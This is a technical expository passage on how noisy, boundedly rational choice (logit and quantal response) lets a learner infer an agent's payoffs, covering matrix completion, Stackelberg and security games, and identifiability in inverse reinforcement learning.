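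The choice between five cents and six is also a problem for the logit formula. The payoff gap is tiny, yet hardly anyone chooses wrongly, because the comparison is so easy. A learner using the formula would infer an enormous gap from the lack of errors. Ryan considers this a major limitation of models that base choice probabilities on payoff differences, since people rarely pick an option that is plainly worse.

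### Noise before a coarse measurement

Engineers use a similar effect, called dithering. A scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram shows 2 every time someone weighs a 2.3 kg parcel. If each weighing adds a random amount, evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5 kg, the scale shows 3 in 30% of weighings and 2 in the rest. The average reading is then 2.3 instead of 2, although each individual reading is less reliable.

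A perfectly rational choice between two options shows only which payoff is higher. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies how well a learner can recover a table of numbers from measurements this coarse. The rows might be viewers and the columns films, with each entry giving how much a viewer likes a film. The learner sees a thumbs up or a thumbs down for some entries. A thumbs up means the entry plus a random shift was at least zero, so each viewer behaves like an agent whose payoffs vary randomly. The paper also assumes the table has low rank, which means roughly that a few traits of viewers and films account for all the entries.

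Without noise, the learner can't recover the entries even in the simplest case, where each entry is one number for the viewer multiplied by one number for the film. If all these numbers are positive, every viewer gives every film a thumbs up, whether the entries are 0.01 or 100, so the learner couldn't tell how large the entries are even from the complete table of thumbs. With noise, the number of thumbs the learner needs for a table with d rows and d columns grows only in proportion to d times the rank, although the table has d² entries.

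Suppose the entries lie between −α and α, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Davenport and colleagues prove that the average squared error of their estimate is at most a constant times

α(α + σ) · exp(α²/2σ²) · √(r(d₁ + d₂)/n)

where r is the rank, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of rows and columns, and n is the number of thumbs. The exponential term explodes when there is little noise, while α + σ grows when there is a lot. The bound is lowest when σ is about 1.3 times α. When σ is a quarter of α, it is about 1,200 times higher. An upper bound can exaggerate the error, but Davenport and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, so a learner with too little noise really does need far more data. In their simulations, the learner saw 15% of the entries of a table with 500 rows and 500 columns. Its error was high when there was very little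 noise, high again when there was so much that each thumb was close to a coin toss, and lowest in between.

Noise helps here only because the measurement is coarse. A learner who could read the entries directly would prefer no noise. But when the noise is about as large as the entries, the thumbs are nearly as informative as the exact noisy values.

These learners never have to see the same choice twice. Each viewer judges a film once, and the learner uses the structure of the table to combine the judgements. A learner who knows that a few features determine an agent's payoffs could likewise combine many choices that each occur only once. Davenport and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 real film ratings from one to five stars, which they reduced to "above average" or "below average". It correctly predicted whether unseen ratings were above or below average 73% of the time, compared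 with 60% for a standard method that used the full star ratings. The test checked only these predictions, not how well the method recovers the strength of real preferences.

Engineers can also add the dither themselves. *From Quasi-Isometric Embeddings to Finite-Volume Property* (2023) belongs to a line of work that uses this dither to complete tables from coarse data. An engineer who adds noise knows its distribution, while a learner watching an agent has to assume one.

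### What a complete policy reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a noisy agent can reveal everything about a reward in a situation where a rational agent reveals nothing. They measure this by mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the agent's policy reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing, including the exact probability of each action.

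The proof uses an agent with two actions and one state. One action has a reward θ, a whole number from 1 to N, with every value equally likely beforehand. The other action has a reward of 0. A rational agent always takes the rewarded action, so its policy is the same for every θ and the mutual information is zero.

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the rewarded action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λθ))

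This probability rises with θ, so each value of θ has its own policy. A learner who knows λ and the exact policy can work out θ, which removes all log₂(N) bits of uncertainty. Since N can be as large as one likes, there is no limit to how much more informative the noisy agent can be.

The noisy agent can reveal so much because its policy is a probability, which can have unlimited decimal places. An agent that doesn't randomise has only two possible policies in this example, one for each action, so it could convey at most one bit about θ even if it deliberately used its behaviour as a code. Chan and colleagues show that with more states and actions, the limit for such agents is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions.

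A learner who sees only T independent choices does not get all those decimal places. The probability is the same each time, so the order of the choices is irrelevant, and all the evidence about θ is in the number of times the agent took the rewarded action. That number can be anything from 0 to T, so it has T + 1 possible values and carries at most log₂(T + 1) bits of information. A hundred choices can supply at most 6.7 bits, and a thousand at most 10. To identify one reward out of a million, the learner would need at least about a million choices.

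The learner usually needs many more choices than this limit suggests. Suppose θ is between 1 and 8, and λ is 1. Identifying θ takes 3 bits. On average, the first choice supplies about 0.09 bits and no later choice supplies more, so the learner needs at least 35 choices. In practice, high rewards take far longer to tell apart. An agent with a reward of 7 makes an error about once in 1,100 choices, and an agent with a reward of 8 about once in 3,000. After a hundred choices, either would probably look exactly like a rational agent.

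The proof also depends on the learner knowing λ, since otherwise it could recover only the product λθ.

The noise can still help despite both problems. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that some noisy agents revealed more about their payoffs than rational ones did when the learner saw only short sequences of behaviour.

Knowing θ is more useful to a learner than copying a rational agent when the surroundings change. Chan and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the agent must now choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives it θ with some probability and −1 otherwise. If the probability of winning is 2/21, the gamble is worth taking only when θ is at least 10. A learner that had watched a rational agent in the old surroundings could not tell which option to choose, but one that knew a Boltzmann agent's exact policy would choose correctly for any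 such gamble.

### The best amount of noise

The learner can't measure the gap in payoffs between options if the agent never errs or if it chooses at random. Some amount of noise in between must be best, and one can calculate it for two options.

Let Δ be the payoff gap, and let x = λΔ. The agent picks the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the gap were 1% larger, x would be larger by 0.01x. The slope of p as x changes is p(1 − p), so p would rise by 0.01 · x · p(1 − p). Meanwhile, the frequency that the learner observes in n choices typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Comparing this random error with the effect of a change in the gap gives the standard error of the estimated gap, as a fraction of the gap itself:

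relative standard error = 1 / √(n · x² p(1 − p))

The quantity x²p(1 − p) is the information that each choice supplies about the relative size of the gap. Statisticians call it Fisher information. As x rises from zero, x² grows faster than p(1 − p) shrinks. Later the shrinking wins, because p(1 − p) falls exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x · tanh(x/2) = 2

and the solution is x ≈ 2.4. The agent then picks the better option about 92% of the time and errs about 8% of the time.

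*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version of this trade-off. In its game, a follower responds to a leader by quantal response and has costs that depend on several unknown parameters. If the costs are linear in the parameters, the information per observation is λ² times a covariance, which measures how much the parameters' effects on cost vary across the actions the follower might take. A higher λ increases λ² but also concentrates the follower's choices on fewer actions, which reduces the covariance.

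The table below gives the number of choices the learner needs to observe to estimate the gap with a standard error of 10%, if it knows λ. The last column gives the number it needs to identify the better option with 95% reliability by picking the option the agent chose more often.

| x = λΔ | Error rate | Choices to measure the gap to 10% | Expected errors among those choices | Choices to identify the better option |
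|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10,100 | 4,550 | 270 |
| 1 | 27% | 509 | 137 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 228 | 19 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 602 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.2 the learner sees thousands of errors but learns little from each. The agent picks the better option 55.0% of the time, and would do so 55.5% of the time if the gap were 10% larger. Detecting such a small difference takes about 10,000 choices.

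At x = 10 the learner has the opposite problem, because almost all of its information comes from extremely rare errors. It can expect one error in 22,000 choices, and there is a 37% chance that it will see none, in which case it could conclude only that the gap is large. The formula for the standard error assumes a reasonable number of errors, so 22,000 is only a rough guide.

The noise level does not have to be exactly right. For any x between about 1.1 and 4.5, the learner needs at most twice the minimum number of choices. This range corresponds to error rates from about 25% down to 1%.

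A bigger difficulty is that the best λ depends on the payoff gap, so no single level of noise is best for an agent with both small and large gaps. At the laboratory value of 7.6, people's choices have the best level of noise for measuring a gap of about 0.32, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The learner would need about 2,900 choices to measure a gap of 0.05, because people would be choosing almost at random, and about 3,500 to measure a gap of 1, because they would hardly ever make a mistake.

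When a gap is too large to measure directly, the learner can use intermediate options to measure it in smaller steps. Suppose x is 10 for options A and E, and options B, C and D divide the gap into four equal steps. Each step then has an x of 2.5, close to the ideal. With 57 choices for each step, the learner can estimate each log-odds with a standard error of 0.5. The four estimates add up to about 10, with a standard error of 1, or 10%. This takes 228 choices, compared with 22,000 for A and E alone. The method works only if suitable intermediate options exist, which Debreu's solvability condition guarantees, and if the learner can get the agent to choose between them.

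If the learner can adjust the stakes, there is no longer a best amount of noise. Suppose it can add a known amount to one of the payoffs, as in the repeated tasks of Amin and colleagues. The information per choice about Δ, measured in units of payoff, is λ²p(1 − p). For a given λ, this is greatest when the added amount makes the agent indifferent, so that p is one half and the information is λ²/4, which grows with λ. Once the learner has brought the agent close to indifference, it needs about 690 choices to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.01 if λ is 7.6, but only about 7 if λ is 76. The learner should therefore prefer a more rational agent if it can adjust the stakes, and some noise if it can't.

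The leader that Chen, Lei and colleagues study has some of this control. Before each round, it picks the action that should give the most information, according to its current estimate of the follower's parameters. It then observes the follower's response and updates the estimate. They prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters if the leader knows λ and different parameters lead to different behaviour.

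### Which option, and by how much

Errors don't help a learner identify which of two options the agent prefers. The agent chooses the better option with probability p, which rises with λ whatever the size of the gap, so the last column of the table falls steadily. When x = 10, a single choice is enough to make the learner almost certain which option is better, but it needs thousands of choices to find out how much better.

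A quantal responder's errors are informative because the agent's payoffs determine how often they happen. The learner can't get the same information by adding noise to a rational agent's choices. It could produce a record with the ideal error rate by reversing each recorded choice with a probability of, for example, 8%. But it would have to use the same probability for every pair of options, because it doesn't know which pairs have small gaps. The added errors therefore wouldn't depend on the agent's payoffs.

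Noise also helps with rankings in one respect. From a fixed menu of three or more options, a rational agent reveals only its favourite. Suppose instead the commuter is a quantal responder, and λ times her payoffs is 3 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking. She takes the train 84% of the time, takes the bus 11% and walks 4%. Because she takes the bus almost three times as often as she walks, the learner can infer that she prefers the bus to walking.

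### Errors that carry no information

The argument so far relies on errors becoming rarer as the payoff gap grows, but trembles are equally likely at every gap. If an agent's only errors are trembles, and they make it pick the worse of two options 5% of the time, p is 0.95 for every positive gap. Any sequence of choices is then equally likely whether the gap is small or large, so the choices give the learner no information about its size.

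A learner who mistook trembles for quantal response could still apply the log-odds formula. An error rate of 5% on every choice gives log-odds of 2.94, so the learner would infer that every pair of options had the same payoff gap. If the commuter goes to the wrong platform on 5% of mornings, whether the mistake would delay her by a minute or an hour, the learner would conclude that she minds both delays equally.

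The same thing can happen over part of the range. Ryan describes an agent whose probability of choosing the better option rises with the payoff gap until it reaches 75%, then stays there. If options a and b are both far better than c, the agent picks each of them over c 75% of the time, even if it prefers a to b, so the learner can detect that preference only by comparing a and b directly. Davenport and colleagues describe the same limit in their problem, where nobody can recover the sizes of the entries if the curve relating entries to thumbs is perfectly flat.

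If an agent makes both kinds of error, even rare trembles can make large payoff gaps practically impossible to measure directly. Suppose the agent chooses at random 2% of the time, so that trembles cause an error in 1% of its choices, and follows the logit formula otherwise. Even if the learner knows the rate of trembling, it can't tell which errors are trembles. At x = 2.4, where most errors still come from quantal response, the number of choices needed to measure the gap to within 10% rises only from 228 to about 260. At x = 5, it rises from about 600 to about 1,500. At x = 10, trembles outnumber the informative errors by about 220 to one, and the number of choices needed rises from 22,000 to about 5 million.

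## How many observations does it take to learn a follower's payoffs in a Stackelberg game?

If a leader has m actions and a follower has n, the follower's payoffs form an m × n table with entries v_ij. Wu and colleagues ask how many of the follower's responses the leader must see to learn these payoffs, if he is a quantal responder and she knows his λ. When she commits to a strategy x, which plays action i with probability x_i, his expected payoff from action j is Σ_i x_i v_ij, and he chooses j with probability proportional to exp(λ Σ_i x_i v_ij).

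The leader can learn only the n − 1 payoff gaps within each row of the follower's payoff matrix, or m(n − 1) numbers in all, because adding a constant to a whole row leaves his behaviour unchanged. If she could see his exact response probabilities, each of her strategies would give her n − 1 log-odds, one for each of his other actions against a reference action. So m strategies would give m(n − 1) equations for m(n − 1) unknowns. Wu and colleagues prove that m strategies are enough if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

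The simplest choice is to play each of her m actions with certainty. Dividing the log-odds of his responses to action i by λ gives his payoff gaps in row i. She can then predict his response to any mixture, since the log-odds against a mixture are the weighted average of the log-odds against its parts. For example, if he chooses A over B with odds of 9 to 1 when she plays up, and chooses them equally often when she plays down, then his odds against an equal mixture are 3 to 1. She doesn't need λ for this prediction, only to express the gaps in units of payoff or to predict a follower who is more or less rational than this one.

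The number of strategies doesn't depend on n because the leader in Chan and colleagues' proof sees a list of n exact probabilities, which carries an unlimited amount of information. In practice, a leader has no access to these exact values.

### Counting single responses

A real leader sees one action at a time and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Her estimate of the table will contain errors, which Wu and colleagues measure with the "logit distance":

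Φ(V, Ṽ) = (1/mn) Σ_i min_z Σ_j |v_ij − ṽ_ij − z|

Here V is the true table and Ṽ is the estimate. Adding a constant to a row doesn't matter, so the distance is the average error per entry that remains after shifting each row of the estimate by the constant z that fits best.

Their main theorem says that the leader can bring this distance down to ε/λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of responses of the order of

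m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any of his actions against any of the strategies she uses.

The proof recovers payoffs from response frequencies. Suppose she knows every response probability to within a factor of about 1 ± ε. Taking logarithms turns this factor into an added error of about ε, and dividing by λ leaves an error of about ε/λ in the payoffs. An action he plays with probability p appears about Np times in N responses, so the relative error of her estimate is about 1/√(Np). For example, she needs about 10,000 responses to estimate a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value. The bound depends on ρ because his rarest action is the hardest to estimate. It includes the factor m because she has to do this for m strategies. The logarithm in the bound covers the risk that any one of the mn estimates is badly wrong.

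Playing her actions one at a time also stops the errors from growing. If she played mixtures, she would have to solve a system of equations to separate the rows, and if the mixtures were nearly alike, a small error in the log-odds could become a very large error in the payoffs.

Wu and colleagues describe the bound as tight. Their lower-bound proof shows that, in the worst case, no method can estimate all the response frequencies to within a factor of 1 ± ε from fewer observations. It does not rule out a method that recovers the payoffs without estimating every frequency that accurately. Since the logit distance is an average, it can be small even if the learner gets a few rare entries wrong.

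### A dominated action

Wu and colleagues motivate their work with the game mentioned earlier, in which the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from the other whatever the leader does. The full table, with the leader's payoff first in each cell, shows what she gains from knowing the gap between the follower's two payoffs.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
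| **Row 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

Row 2 is the leader's best choice against a rational follower, who always plays action 2. But a quantal responder with λ = 8 plays action 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or about 31%. Against this follower, row 2 gives the leader about −29.9 on average, while row 1 gives her about 31.6.

The leader can also estimate the payoff gap from how often the follower makes mistakes. The log-odds of action 2 are log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, and dividing by 8 gives a gap of 0.1. After 1,000 responses, her estimate would have a standard error of about 0.009.

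In this game she hardly needs such a precise estimate. If he never errs, row 1 gives her only 0.2 less than row 2, and row 1 is the better choice if he plays action 1 more than about once in a thousand times. Row 2 becomes the better choice only when his λ exceeds about 69, which is well above the laboratory estimates for people.

### From payoffs to a good commitment

Another theorem in the same paper concerns a leader who has learned the follower's payoffs approximately and wants to choose a good strategy to commit to against a perfectly rational follower. A small error in the payoffs could make her expect the wrong response. Wu and colleagues measure this danger with the "inducibility gap" σ. For each of the follower's actions, some leader strategy makes that action better for him than all his others by the widest margin, and σ is the smallest of these margins.

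If σ is more than 5ε and the logit distance is at most ε/(mn), the leader can construct a commitment that earns within the order of ε/σ of the best possible payoff. She takes the best commitment for the estimated payoffs and mixes in a little of the strategy that makes the intended response most attractive to the follower. This lowers her payoff slightly, but it makes the intended response better than the alternatives by enough that it remains the follower's best response despite the errors in her estimate.

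The proofs of the two theorems are more compatible than their statements. As stated, one requires a distance of ε/(mn) and the other provides ε/λ. Closing that difference in a game with ten actions on each side would multiply the number of responses by (100/λ)², which is about 160 when λ is 8. But in the proofs, counting gives a bound on the error of every entry, and the robust commitment needs only the largest error to be small. The mn appears because the logit distance is an average, which can be small even when one error is large.

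More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover the dominated action above. No strategy makes action 1 the follower's best response, so σ is −0.1. The theorem is also about commitments against a rational follower, whereas the example is about the damage an irrational one can do.

### PURE and PURE-Exp

PURE, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, is the procedure from the proof. The leader plays each of her actions with certainty in turn, counts the follower's responses, and finds the payoffs that make those responses most likely. This last step is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver will not get stuck at a merely local optimum. They argue that the method also suits practice, because followers may misjudge the probabilities in a randomised strategy. A platform may also be unable to change its prices thousands of times, but it can often keep a few prices in place and watch many customers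 respond to each.

PURE can fail when the follower is nearly rational. If he gives the same response every time, the other actions have a count of zero, and the logarithm of zero can't be used as an estimate. To handle this, when the responses to action i are concentrated on a single action, PURE-Exp has the leader replace action i with an equal mixture of i and a randomly drawn strategy, discard the old counts, and start again.

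Suppose the follower prefers A by 1 when the leader plays up, and B by 1 when she plays down. With λ = 8, he chooses the worse action about once in 3,000 times, whichever she plays. If she plays up with probability 3/4, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the mistake becomes about 50 times as common. Mixing therefore gives the leader some control over the stakes, though less than the standard gamble does. It can't help with an action that is equally bad in every row, because no mixture makes it more attractive to him.

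All the experiments use simulated followers who obey the quantal response formula. Wu and colleagues say they could not get the human data, which is proprietary, and that a fixed data set would also not let the leader choose her strategies. By default, m and n are both 10 and λ is 8. The results are averages over five random games.

In the test of game size, the leader sees 10⁷ responses, which is more than 100,000 for each of the 90 payoff gaps in a ten-by-ten game. Wu and colleagues report that the error grows almost linearly with m, "exactly as Theorem 2 predicts". But in the theorem, the number of responses needed is linear in m. If the number of responses is fixed, doubling m should raise the error by only about 40%, so either the error grows faster than the theory suggests or the description is imprecise.

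Results were mixed across values of the rationality parameter λ from 0.5 to 16. The error fell more slowly when λ was low, because each response gave little information about the payoffs, and varied more from game to game when λ was high, especially early on. Learning also slowed when a bonus added to one action in each row made the follower's best response clearer. PURE-Exp did better than PURE when the follower was more rational, but its results also got worse as λ rose further.

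PURE beat a learner that spread its million responses over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 randomly drawn strategies, which left fewer responses for each strategy. Both learners faced the same noisy followers, so this result shows the value of choosing strategies well but provides little evidence about the effect of noise. With 100,000 strategies or more, the other learner also had to use a less reliable optimisation method, which explains part of its poor performance.

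### The cost hidden in ρ

The bound seems to say that the number of responses grows only slightly faster than m. Wu and colleagues add that 1/ρ is of the order of n for "typical" boundedly rational agents, and in their random games it did grow roughly linearly with n. But ρ also depends on λ. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the worst case is an action that pays 0 while all the others pay 1. The follower then plays it with probability

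ρ = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(λ))

so 1/ρ is of the order of n·exp(λ). Treating exp(λ) as a constant hides a lot. It is 55 when λ is 4 and almost nine million when λ is 16, and both values are within the range of laboratory estimates.

A higher λ also helps, because the theorem's error bound is ε/λ. To learn the payoffs to a fixed accuracy, the leader can let ε grow in proportion to λ. The worst-case number of responses is then proportional to exp(λ)/λ², which is lowest at λ = 2. The table shows the figures for a follower with ten actions.

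| λ | Chance of the rarest action | Responses needed, relative to λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 16 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1 in 68 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 490 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1 in 27,000 | 25 |
| 16 | 1 in 80 million | 18,500 |

This is the same trade-off as for a choice between two options, where the best value of λ times the payoff gap was 2.4. A better proof would not eliminate it. If an action has a payoff of 0 in every row and the others have a payoff of 1, nothing the leader does will make the follower choose that action more often. At λ = 16 the leader would have to wait for about 80 million responses to see it once, and any method of measuring its payoff would need that many.

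So the follower's noise helps the leader most when it is fairly heavy. A follower with a λ of 2 choosing between actions with payoffs of 1 and 0 picks the wrong one 12% of the time. Most people in laboratory experiments are more rational than that, though they usually choose between payoffs closer together than 0 and 1.

### Is the comparison with rational followers fair?

Wu and colleagues contrast their bound with the results of Letchford and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues for perfectly rational followers. With 20 actions on each side, the upper limit on the number of corners that Peng and colleagues' algorithm has to check is almost three trillion. In a game of the same size, a leader facing a quantal responder might want to learn every payoff to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. If the follower's rarest response has a probability of 1%, the expression in Wu and colleagues' theorem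 comes to about three million responses, leaving out constant factors. In the worst case, it comes to 1.6 billion at λ = 8 and 1.2 trillion at λ = 16. Their bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of actions, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with λ.

The two kinds of result also address different problems, since the algorithms for rational followers are designed to find the best commitment rather than the payoffs. Those algorithms also don't require λ to be known.

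The game with the hidden action shows how much the goal matters. In it, A pays the follower x, B pays him 1 − x and C always pays him 0.5000005. A leader who searches at random needs about a million tries to find out that a rational follower would ever play C. A quantal responder with λ = 8 plays C about once in 56 times even when the leader always plays up, so she learns almost at once that C appeals to him.

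But if she wants to know whether a *rational* follower would ever choose C, she has to establish that C's payoff is 0.0000005 higher than A's and B's at x = 1/2. This takes about a trillion responses from the noisy follower, but only one from a rational follower at x = 1/2. The inducibility gap in this game is also 0.0000005, so the theorem about commitments requires extremely accurate payoff estimates too.

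A leader who will keep facing the noisy follower doesn't need that seventh decimal place, because at x = 1/2 he plays C about a third of the time whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the alternatives. She can never get him to play C more often than that, so a large payoff from C is worth much less to her than it would be with a rational follower. Noise makes it easier to learn how to deal with a noisy follower, partly because she has less to learn. But learning from him what a rational follower with the same payoffs would do can still take many observations.

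### Three strategies in security games

Learning from a noisy follower's response frequencies goes back to work on security games. In *Three Strategies to Success*, Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) showed that a defender can learn an attacker's payoffs from his responses to three strategies, however many targets there are.

In this model, the attacker's payoff from target t is w_t p_t + c_t, where p_t is the probability that the defender covers the target, c_t is the target's attraction when it has no cover, and w_t, which is normally negative, is the effect of cover. Both w_t and c_t already include the factor λ. With n targets there are 2n unknowns, but one c_t can be fixed because adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the attacker's choice probabilities. That leaves 2n − 1. Each defender strategy gives n − 1 log-odds equations, so two strategies give 2n − 2, which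 is one too few, and three give enough.

The three strategies have to differ sufficiently. The number of responses the defender needs for each is of the order of

log(n/δ) / (ρ(ενκ)²)

where ε is the allowed error in the payoffs and ν is the smallest difference in cover between any two of the strategies on any target. The number κ falls to zero if one strategy is a mixture of the other two. Such a strategy adds nothing, since the defender could have predicted the responses to it. The formula contains ρ again, and Haghtalab and colleagues simply assume that it doesn't shrink faster than a polynomial in n.

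They point out that the search needed against a rational attacker may lead the defender to play very bad strategies. Against a noisy attacker, she can use three strategies that already seem good or that past defenders happened to use.

They also provide the guarantee that is missing for general games. If the defender knows the attacker's payoffs to within ε, and her own payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then the strategy that looks best to her earns within 8ε of the most she could get against the real noisy attacker. This is because errors of ε in the payoffs change each predicted attack probability by a factor of at most exp(2ε). The same argument works for any table of payoffs.

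In simulations with 8, 12 and 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks per strategy were enough to predict the probability of an attack on each target to within about two percentage points. Haghtalab and colleagues compare this with wildlife protection, where rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. At that rate, collecting enough data for three strategies would take several years. Rangers also record the patrols that took place rather than the randomised strategy behind them, so an analyst has to guess which patrols came from the same strategy, for example by treating each winter as one strategy.

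Data from experiments in which people played the attacker also support the advice to vary the defender's strategies. Each game had five defender strategies and only 30 to 50 recorded attacks. Payoffs estimated from the three most different strategies fitted the attacks better than payoffs estimated from the three most similar ones in 19 of 22 games in one data set and in 7 of 8 in another. This is weaker evidence that the estimated payoffs were right, because the true payoffs were unknown and the attacks used to judge the fit included those used for the estimates.

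The result depends on the simple form of the payoffs. If an attacker's payoff can be any polynomial of degree d in the cover, Haghtalab and colleagues need 2d + 1 strategies, some of which must give certain targets exactly the same cover. Historical data would rarely satisfy that condition.

### Learning by watching

The leader in these results changes her strategy to learn. An outsider who watches two players repeat the same equilibrium is in a worse position. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the outsider's problem in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players respond noisily to each other, as in McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium, and the learner knows λ.

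Because the game is zero-sum, both players' choices are evidence about the same payoff table. The first player's log-odds give m − 1 equations and the second player's give n − 1. If each player has ten actions, that makes 18 equations for a table with 100 entries. The learner can therefore recover the table only if it depends in a known way on at most m + n − 2 unknown parameters, such as the prices and distances that determine a delivery company's profit. Liao and colleagues prove that recovery is possible exactly when there are as many independent equations as parameters.

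When that condition holds, the learner counts how often each player takes each action, puts the frequencies into the equations, and solves them by least squares. The total squared error over the table is then of the order of

(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N

after N rounds. Rare actions matter here too, even though ρ is absent from the formula, since the argument starts only once the errors in the frequencies are smaller than the smallest probability. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues report the whole set of payoffs that fit. More data makes the boundary of this set more accurate but doesn't shrink it to a point.

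*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) shows that payoffs in the set can lead to opposite decisions, even though they all explain the behaviour. Suppose a leader always plays up with probability one half, and the follower always splits his choices evenly between left and right. In one game that fits this behaviour, the follower's advantage from playing left is x − 1/2, where x is the probability of up. In another, it is 1/2 − x. At x = 1/2 both advantages are zero, so the two games produce the same behaviour however long play continues.

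Suppose the leader gets 1 when the follower plays left and 0 otherwise. In the first game she should always play up, and in the second she should always play down. If λ is 8, the right choice earns her 0.98 on average and the wrong one 0.02. She can't tell from the record which game she is in, however long the record is. Bergerault and colleagues prove that such a pair of games exists for any fixed leader strategy, so no algorithm can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half. Noise doesn't solve this identification problem, but a handful of responses to a different leader strategy would.

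### Choosing which strategy to try next

PURE devotes the same effort to each of the leader's actions, although she may learn much more from some than from others. The method of Chen, Lei and colleagues instead picks the action with the most Fisher information. With several unknown parameters the information is a matrix, so the leader has to choose whether to maximise the sum of its diagonal entries, its determinant or its smallest eigenvalue. Maximising the determinant reduces the volume of the region that probably contains the parameters, while maximising the smallest eigenvalue improves the estimate in the direction she knows least about.

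Chen, Lei and colleagues prove that after many rounds the error has a bell-shaped distribution that narrows as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They don't say how many rounds it takes for this to be a good approximation. Their proof also assumes that different parameters lead to different behaviour under *every* action the leader might take, so it doesn't cover the pair of games above.

A second method is for a leader who can't ignore her own costs while she learns. In each round she minimises her expected cost minus a bonus for information, and the weight on the bonus falls to zero over time. When both players' costs are quadratic, her strategy converges to the best commitment.

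Bergerault and colleagues prove bounds for a finite number of responses. They judge the learner by the leader's loss when she commits according to the estimated payoffs, so errors that don't affect her decision don't count. The follower's payoffs depend on d unknown parameters through known features. They show that for any method there is a game in which the expected loss after K responses is at least

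(R/44) √(d/K)

where R is the size of the leader's largest payoff. (This holds when d is at least 32 and K at least 4d.) In the game that proves it, one of her d actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what she wants, and she has to find out which. With 100 actions and 10,000 responses, she loses at least about 0.2% of R. Halving the loss takes four times as many responses, and no clever choice of strategies can change that rate.

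In their algorithm, after a warm-up, the leader computes the payoffs that make the responses so far most likely, then picks the strategy that should most reduce her uncertainty about the parameters she is least sure of. With high probability, her loss is of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on λ and the payoff scale. This matches the lower bound in K but is larger by a factor of √d. They also state a bound on the average loss that matches in both K and d.

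The exponential cost comes back in the warm-up. Its length is of the order of

λS · exp(2λS) · n · d²

up to logarithmic factors, where S limits the size of the payoffs, which lie between −S and S. Since 2S is the widest possible payoff gap, exp(2λS) is the same kind of term that ρ hides in the bound of Wu and colleagues. It affects only the warm-up, after which the rate is as good as it can be. But a leader whose follower is fairly rational might never finish the warm-up.

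In practice she may not need the warm-up. Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers among 23 locations. A poacher's payoff depends, through three parameters, on the value of the animals at a location and on how much of the time rangers cover it. If S is the length of the true parameter vector, the formula gives a warm-up of about 100,000 responses. The experiments used either 50 responses or none, and the choice made little difference.

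Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm did at least as well as all the other methods for up to 1,600 poacher actions, although some of them had the advantage of data from rangers who already played the best strategy. The difference was small when the rangers' aim stayed the same, and larger when they had to use the learned payoffs for new aims, such as protecting particular areas. With new aims, methods that had data from only one patrol strategy did worse, as the theory would suggest.

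The simulated poachers follow the quantal response formula with a λ of about 2.2, which the learner knows. With payoffs no larger than 1, this λ puts their noise close to the level at which learning payoffs takes the fewest observations. The simulated poachers also don't try to mislead the rangers, whereas a real poacher who knew the rangers were learning might.

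## How much of a reward function does a noisy planner reveal?

In the games so far, the follower's choice did not affect the options he would face later. Many agents must plan ahead because their actions affect which state, or situation, they will be in next. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is again the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ for each period it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

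Suppose the commuter buys an old car that is always either sound or worn. If she has it serviced one month, it is sound the next, and if she skips the service, it is worn. She skips 90% of the time when the car is sound and 50% when it is worn.

A noisy planner chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's long-run value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

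Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the states the action may lead to. V(s′) is the value of being in s′, taking the agent's noise into account, and equals (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ(s′, a)), where the sum is over actions. The log-odds of choosing one action over another are λ times the difference in their long-run values, so they combine immediate rewards with expectations about the future.

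If λ is 1, the commuter's log-odds of skipping a service are 2.2 when the car is sound and 0 when it is worn. The 0 means servicing a worn car and skipping the service have the same long-run value for her. She may mind neither the cost of a service nor the condition of her car, or she may find the service expensive but value having a sound car next month exactly enough to make up for it.

### One free number per state

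With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|·|A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so a policy supplies only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers. However long the learner watches the agent, it has one number too few for each state. With 100 states and five actions, it has 400 numbers from which to work out 500 rewards.

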